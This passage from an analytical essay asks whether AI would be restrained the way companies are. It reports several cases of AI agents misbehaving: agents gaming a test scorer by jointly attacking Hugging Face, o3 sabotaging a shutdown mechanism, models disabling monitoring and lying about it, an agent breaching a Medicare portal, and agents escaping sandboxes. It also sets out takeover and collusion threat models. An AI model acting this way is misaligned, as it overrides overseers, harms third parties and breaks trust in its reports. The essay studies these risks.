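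Incoherence might also be easier to remove from AI than from a company. Averaging a system's answers from n independent attempts at a question divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose bias² is 1 and variance is 9, so that 90% of the error is incoherent. Averaging 32 attempts cuts the variance to about 0.28 and the total error from 10 to about 1.28. Only 22% of the remaining error is incoherent, and the rest is consistent error, the kind doomers fear. Hägele and colleagues tried averaging with o4-mini on science questions, and the variance fell at the predicted rate.

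They point out that averaging is often impractical when actions can't be undone. Nobody can average 32 bank transfers after sending them. But a group of AI systems could deliberate 32 times before making one transfer. A company can't have an employee approach a problem afresh 32 times, because the employee would remember the earlier attempts.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at political forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The best test of AI's persuasiveness so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers are from Oxford, two other universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI.

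In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift towards the policy, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
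|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 expert debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies they expected to argue best. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and the chance of a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated score matched the AI's average.

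The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

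This matters for the comparison with organisations because the experiments matched the AI against one person at a time. A political campaign could have several people draft replies to the same voter, or give its staff prepared passages to paste in. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text. The experiments therefore don't show that AI would beat a campaign team. They also don't test people who use AI tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's supervisors to do.

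In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The experiment measured behaviour with real money, but a small gift to a well-known charity is a weak test of whether AI can make people act against their own interests.

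Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The prediction that trained humans would match AI at persuasion in text conversations was wrong. The narrower prediction about people's own interests remains open. It is also unclear how AI compares with humans when persuasion happens by voice or in person, when the stakes are high, or when the listener already trusts the person making the argument. For example, a doctor who has treated a patient for years may be more persuasive than any stranger.

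Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could give more influence to companies, campaigns and states that can afford to use it widely, or to the companies that build it and decide which positions it argues for. If it became cheap, they think it could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. In each case AI would change the balance of power among human organisations, whether or not it had aims of its own.

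### Forecasting and longer tasks

There is much less evidence about forecasting. An AI system has reportedly won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, but a single win could be partly luck. If 50 of 500 equally skilled entrants were AI systems, an AI system would have a 10% chance of coming first. Repeated wins on political questions, against trained forecasters who could use AI themselves, would be a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

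METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a more general kind of ability. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the estimate was about 3.5 minutes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

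Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most important work. Suppose a system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, and is equally likely to make a ruinous mistake at every point in a task. It would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person less than about 14 minutes. The Knight Institute essay calls this kind of problem a "capability-reliability gap" and regards it as a major barrier to useful AI agents. It also argues that the tasks easiest to score are the least like real professional work. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practise law.

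Longer task horizons are nevertheless evidence against the idea that more capable AI will be too incoherent to achieve much. A system that kept losing track of its goal couldn't finish work that takes a person two days. A commenter on the criticism of *The Hot Mess of AI* similarly argued that the industry is trying to build systems that can pursue a goal for longer.

### The Hugging Face incident

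In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

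Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and they began looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The agents behaved like an organisation in several ways. One became a coordinator after reasoning that it should build a way to delegate work instead of doing everything itself. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents also developed words for claiming a job or telling others to stop. METR thinks they reached milestones together that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached.

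Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This is some support for Arbital's prediction that AI systems will cooperate more readily than employees. But the agents weren't all equally willing. Some looked for others with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer.

The agents also had familiar organisational weaknesses, such as duplicating one another's work and sometimes coming into conflict. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would examine how they had got them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up.

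The group was also much less durable than a company. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, including every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, and the group's activity then fell sharply. A company can usually replace managers who leave. But the group formed faster than any company could. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of its first message. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active in the group when the attack began soon took part in it.

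Hundreds of agents failed in the same way and for similar reasons in this incident, which doesn't fit the picture of AI failures as random accidents. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help one another. They could read one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured separate attempts at a task, so its results can't show how errors spread among systems that communicate.

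METR's evidence has limits. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI, which was often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. They couldn't question the main model involved, and they are unsure how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters most for estimating the risk of extinction.

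### Groups of AI agents compared with single agents

The agents at OpenAI organised themselves, and nobody ran the same test with agents that really were isolated. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic and one of them Sohl-Dickstein, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. The agents in each team had different roles and a common goal.

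Ten of the 12 tasks were requests to a consulting firm, based on cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. One was about how a regional bank could increase its profits. According to regulators, the lender Countrywide Financial had sought higher profits by discriminating against borrowers. The other two tasks were to write software. One program chose news articles to attract as many views as possible, and false articles tended to attract more. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

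With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better than single agents at the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, another AI model scored ethics by how well the proposals kept to principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. For the software tasks, ethics meant recommending fewer false articles and missing fewer cases of sepsis. Human raters who judged 74 of the consulting proposals also rated single agents higher on ethics, at an average of 0.72 out of 1 against 0.38 for teams. Single agents refused more requests, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the difference in the scores the AI model gave.

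The reasons resemble those behind corporate scandals. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their parts without considering the whole. When an agent raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored that agent and left it out of later messages. Agents that reviewed one another's code often approved it without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

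These results complicate the argument that AI will be manageable if it has the weaknesses of organisations. In that argument, poor coordination limits what organisations can achieve. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, poor coordination stopped ethical objections from having any effect, but the teams were still more effective than single agents. An AI system could share this weakness with companies and be more dangerous because of it.

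The difference depended heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap almost closed on two kinds of task but did not change on the third. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only some of the consulting tasks. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Teams running GPT-5 mini did badly at business because the model had trouble following instructions, such as those for formatting an email.

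No human company attempted these tasks, so the experiments can't show whether a team of AI agents behaves better or worse than a team of people. When the researchers varied the size of the consulting teams, they used between 3 and 16 agents, so the improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 might not extend to groups of several hundred, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

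## Evidence on whether the restraints on organisations would work on AI

Few organisations do everything they have the power to do. Their own members may refuse or talk to outsiders, rivals of similar strength push back, and courts can punish them. Someone who expects AI to be about as dangerous as organisations assumes that these restraints, or equally effective ones, will work on AI. The evidence consists mostly of arguments about how AI systems would behave, and of what companies and governments did in 2026 when AI agents accessed systems they shouldn't have.

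### Members who refuse or talk

An organisation that plans something terrible needs people to carry it out, and any of them might refuse, resign or ring a journalist. The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose it needs 500 employees, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%.

If 500 copies of one AI system do the same work, and all of them react to the plot in the same way, a 1% chance of exposure leaves a 99% chance that the plot stays secret. Real copies would probably fall between acting identically and acting independently, because different tasks and messages can lead them to behave differently. If they behaved like ten independent groups, each with a 1% chance of exposing the plot, it would stay secret about 90% of the time.

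Uniformity could also help people. If a model reliably refused to take part, all 500 copies would refuse, and the plotter couldn't turn to a more willing employee. But the plotter might retrain the model or switch to another one. Replacing staff with copies therefore replaces hundreds of weak safeguards with a single one, which may be controlled by the organisation it is meant to restrain.

Employees also have interests that differ from their employer's. Arbital gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company might gain a great deal, but the people who arranged the killing would receive little of the gain and would risk prison. An executive may reject a far less shocking plan because she fears prosecution, even if it would probably make the company money. An AI system that cared only about the company's success would not have this reason to refuse.

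However, copies might not share the same interests. *How to Count AIs* points out that someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. A copy of an AI system might likewise want to achieve something itself and care little whether another copy does. The article cites tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. The article takes this as a sign that some models treat their copies as a continuation of themselves. This is weak evidence, because the warning about never running again could have had the same effect on its own.

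People inside AI companies still try to restrain them, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In September 2026 an article described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected a leak, and on 1 October it fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to write to an outside safety researcher.

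The three researchers had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny the leak and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. So it isn't certain that this was whistleblowing. Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to call a missile warning a false alarm is a clearer case of one member holding back an organisation.

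But the dispute shows how many people inside these companies are willing to object. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Balesni as writing, while still at OpenAI, that AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans, which makes him a doomer by the 10% threshold. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of the staff of the leading AI companies.

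It also shows that an employer can make objecting risky. The three wrote in an open letter that such abrupt dismissals discourage others from speaking openly. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

If AI did these employees' work, nobody would be left to sign the petition or talk to the auditor. A company could build AI agents that report wrongdoing to a regulator, but it could also choose not to unless the law required it. Some agents have made their work harder to monitor. The Hans India reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and that in one case Astra reportedly lied to the user about doing so. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, some agents raised ethical objections, but the rest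 of the team ignored them.

### Rivals of similar strength

Even an organisation whose members all obey has to deal with other organisations. A reader told Jenner and Treutlein that better weapons had never let one soldier take over the world. That point is about allies as well as weapons, because the closest a soldier comes to taking over is a military coup, and for that he has to win over a large part of the army.

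Coups are hard partly because most soldiers would rather serve their country than rule it. Plotters also have reason to distrust one another, since someone who breaks an oath to the state may also break a promise to them. Many coups fail, or succeed without producing a stable dictatorship. AI systems that wanted to seize power would have a similar problem if they needed one another's help, especially if they had to plan in secret while people used other AI systems to watch them. One reader added that people own most property now, so an AI might do better by working for them than by rebelling.

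He thought the disagreement depended on whether AI systems would collude. He accepted that they might, because they have more in common with one another than people do, particularly if they are copies. He was therefore unsure whether developers should make AI more cooperative, since this might make it a better assistant but also better at colluding.

The reply was that collusion will probably become likely at some point, but that people could lose control without it. For example, a single system might improve so quickly that it has no rivals of similar strength. This possibility limits how much people can rely on rivalry for protection. Suppose someone gives such a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and is 90% confident that rival systems would keep one another in check if progress were slower. Her overall confidence that rivalry will work should be only 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, unless something else would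 protect people in the fast case.

The reader agreed that an AI would have little reason to work within society if it could outgrow society in less than six months. He was fairly sceptical that an AI would do so that quickly, but he worried that society might adapt too slowly even if it had several years and could clearly see what was coming.

The other possibility is gradual disempowerment, which could happen without breaking any visible rule and would give rivals no coup to expose. The reader compared this to living with companies and states. He wrote that clever marketing sometimes persuades him to buy a dud, but that he is much better off than he would be in the Stone Age, when people had more direct control over their lives.

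His opponent doubted that this would continue. The reasoning was much the same as in Grace's example of a revenue-maximising company, which serves its customers well only until it is strong enough to harm them. AI could make advertising far more persuasive, for example, while other AI systems blocked the advertisements or wrote honest reviews. Nobody knows whether these defences would offset the more persuasive advertising, or whether everyone would eventually meet some form of persuasion that did lasting damage.

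The comparison with coups is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would automatically unite against people. But it depends on potential plotters finding it hard to trust one another, and the Hugging Face incident is some evidence against that, since about 700 agents joined an attack they recognised as unethical. However, those agents left a long record of messages that investigators could read afterwards, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AI systems could coordinate secretly while other systems were watching for coordination.

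Competition also restrains companies less well than it restrains armies. A rival may stop one company from dominating the market, but the fear of falling behind can make both less careful. The staff who signed the petition asked the government to set the pace, which suggests they didn't expect competing companies to slow one another down.

### Law, and a corporate form for AI agents

Law restrains a company because a court can identify it and take its money, but an AI agent may have no fixed identity and own nothing. *How to Count AIs*, by two law professors and a philosopher, opens with an imaginary case set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet, and the assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to his home because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission.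 Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one was responsible or who was in charge of it.

The case raises two problems, which the article calls thin and thick identity. The first is to connect everything an AI does to a human being, and the second is to tell the agents themselves apart by their goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. Thin identity alone would let courts punish only owners and developers, who often can't predict or watch everything an agent does. The article compares this to a legal system in which a court could punish Walmart but not a Walmart employee who went on a murderous rampage.

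Its solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It would work roughly as follows.

1. A person sets up an A-corp, and a public registry records who owns it.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key, with which it can spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts. It can also give other agents narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100.
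3. Anyone who deals with one of these agents checks its credentials against the registry, which takes a fraction of a second.
4. If an agent does harm, investigators trace its permissions back to the A-corp and its owner. The victim can sue the A-corp.

The owner would normally lose no more than she had invested, as with an ordinary company. Courts could make her pay more if, for instance, she had used the A-corp to hide fraud or had given it too little money to cover the harm it might do.

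The A-corp is also supposed to give the AI itself a reason to obey the law. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, and a court could take these away. The agents in charge would therefore have reason to avoid fines, and to give control of the money only to agents that shared their aims. An A-corp that trusted the wrong agents would waste its resources and eventually fail. The article predicts that each surviving A-corp will be a group of agents pursuing one consistent set of goals, which is the kind of unit the law needs to identify. This could work even if AIs feel no fear, as long as they act to protect their resources.

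Some arithmetic shows how much the threat of a fine could achieve. Suppose an A-corp could gain an amount G by breaking the law, and would lose both the gain and all its other assets, A, if a court found out. Breaking the law would pay on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below

G / (G + A).

If the A-corp has $10 million and could gain $2 million, a 17% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. If it has only $100,000, the chance would have to be about 95%. So the threat works best on rich A-corps, and a regulator would have to stop people from setting up poor ones to do risky work.

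The calculation also assumes that an agent weighs penalties against benefits competently. An agent that fails erratically, like many of those studied in *The Hot Mess of AI*, might cause harm however large the fine was.

One objection to the proposal is that a misaligned AI might behave well for years while building up wealth through its A-corp, then turn on people once it was strong enough. A fine would not deter it if it expected to control the courts afterwards. *How to Count AIs* answers that such a system would try to gain resources anyway, and that the authorities could at least see and confiscate those held in an A-corp. A legal way to get richer would also make rebellion less attractive, as in Grace's point about the AI that could achieve most of its goal lawfully. Other A-corps that profited from trade and order would have reason to help stop a rebel.

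Each of these answers has a weakness. The authorities would have to recognise the danger before the system became too strong for them to confiscate anything. The article admits that an A-corp's owner might take all the profits, leaving the AI with nothing to spend on its own aims and so less reason to obey the law, though it suggests that some owners would let a successful AI keep a kind of salary. Other A-corps would help only if they did not collude with the rebel, so the law would again rely on rivalry. The article also says it will address the objection that some catastrophes can happen only once, but it gives no separate answer to it.

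Registration would have to be compulsory. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Agents may present false credentials, criminals may prefer untraceable agents, and even honest businesses may not want to pay for checks. The article therefore proposes that the law require agents acting in public to use A-corps, and make businesses that fail to check credentials share liability for any harm. The scheme would also need countries to recognise one another's registers, which could take a long time to negotiate.

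These rules are best suited to agents that buy, sell and sign contracts. They would have done little about the best-known break-in at a government website in 2026, because the agent responsible found a way to make the server follow its instructions without an account or password.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

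| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and copies public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, notice the email | 84 |
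| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to tell anyone in Australia. The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government, which shows that the organisations meant to restrain AI have weaknesses too. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that AI has cut the time attackers take to exploit a newly found software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. A three-month delay would be far more serious if an agent were trying to do damage.

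This one apparently did little harm. The government believes the agent saw only aggregated health statistics and internal files, with no personal data, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

The law restrained OpenAI even less than the delay suggests. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The federal police opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty. Criminal liability usually depends on a person having known what was happening, and in this case it may be that nobody did. Burke wants to close this gap so that nobody can escape blame by arguing that they didn't know "the computer was loaded".

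On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. It plans a regulator that can test AI models and impose large penalties, and will consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* describes the offence as applying to developers who didn't take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. This offence would be much simpler than the A-corp. It wouldn't depend on which agent did what, and it would put pressure on the company that built the model.

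The strength of the new rules is unclear. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately when a model goes rogue, but UA.News, relaying *The Guardian*, says the review asked the government only to consider such a duty. The government's statement set no deadlines or penalties and didn't define a model that is out of control. On 1 December Information Age still expected the legislation in 2027. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, however, have told parliament they would welcome a legal duty.

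Public pressure seems to have worked faster than the law. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models while tests are running. He said this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI cut its reporting time from twelve weeks to two days without any new law. But it did so after a scandal, and its reporting could slow down again once people stopped paying attention.

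### Pauses and promises

AI companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

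During the 11-day September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company also said they found no easy way out that would have hidden their activity from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, the day it fired the three researchers, though no report links the two decisions.

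The pauses are evidence that people can still switch these systems off. They also led OpenAI to find and fix real weaknesses. But OpenAI decided when the September pause began, what it covered and when the repairs were good enough to end it. A company closer to running out of money, or further behind its rivals, might have decided differently.

Outsiders could check only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on a trial earlier in the year in which their staff worked inside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but they hadn't verified this, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some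 of what METR could publish. Anthropic has offered METR access much like an employee's, but its staff aren't allowed to share the designs of its models. The suspected leak at OpenAI also involved model designs.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Governments have long used these methods to restrain banks and other large companies, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor working under it would need the company to grant access and the staff to speak candidly, and Wang warned that staff may now be afraid to do so.

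Ministers, parliament and the press easily put pressure on OpenAI, which has offices, executives who can be called to testify, and a reputation to protect. Someone who expects AI to be restrained as companies are could cite this as evidence. But pressure on OpenAI restrains its AI only if the company knows what its AI is doing, and for 54 days after the Medicare breach it did not know. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, much of which it had discovered only by going back through old records.
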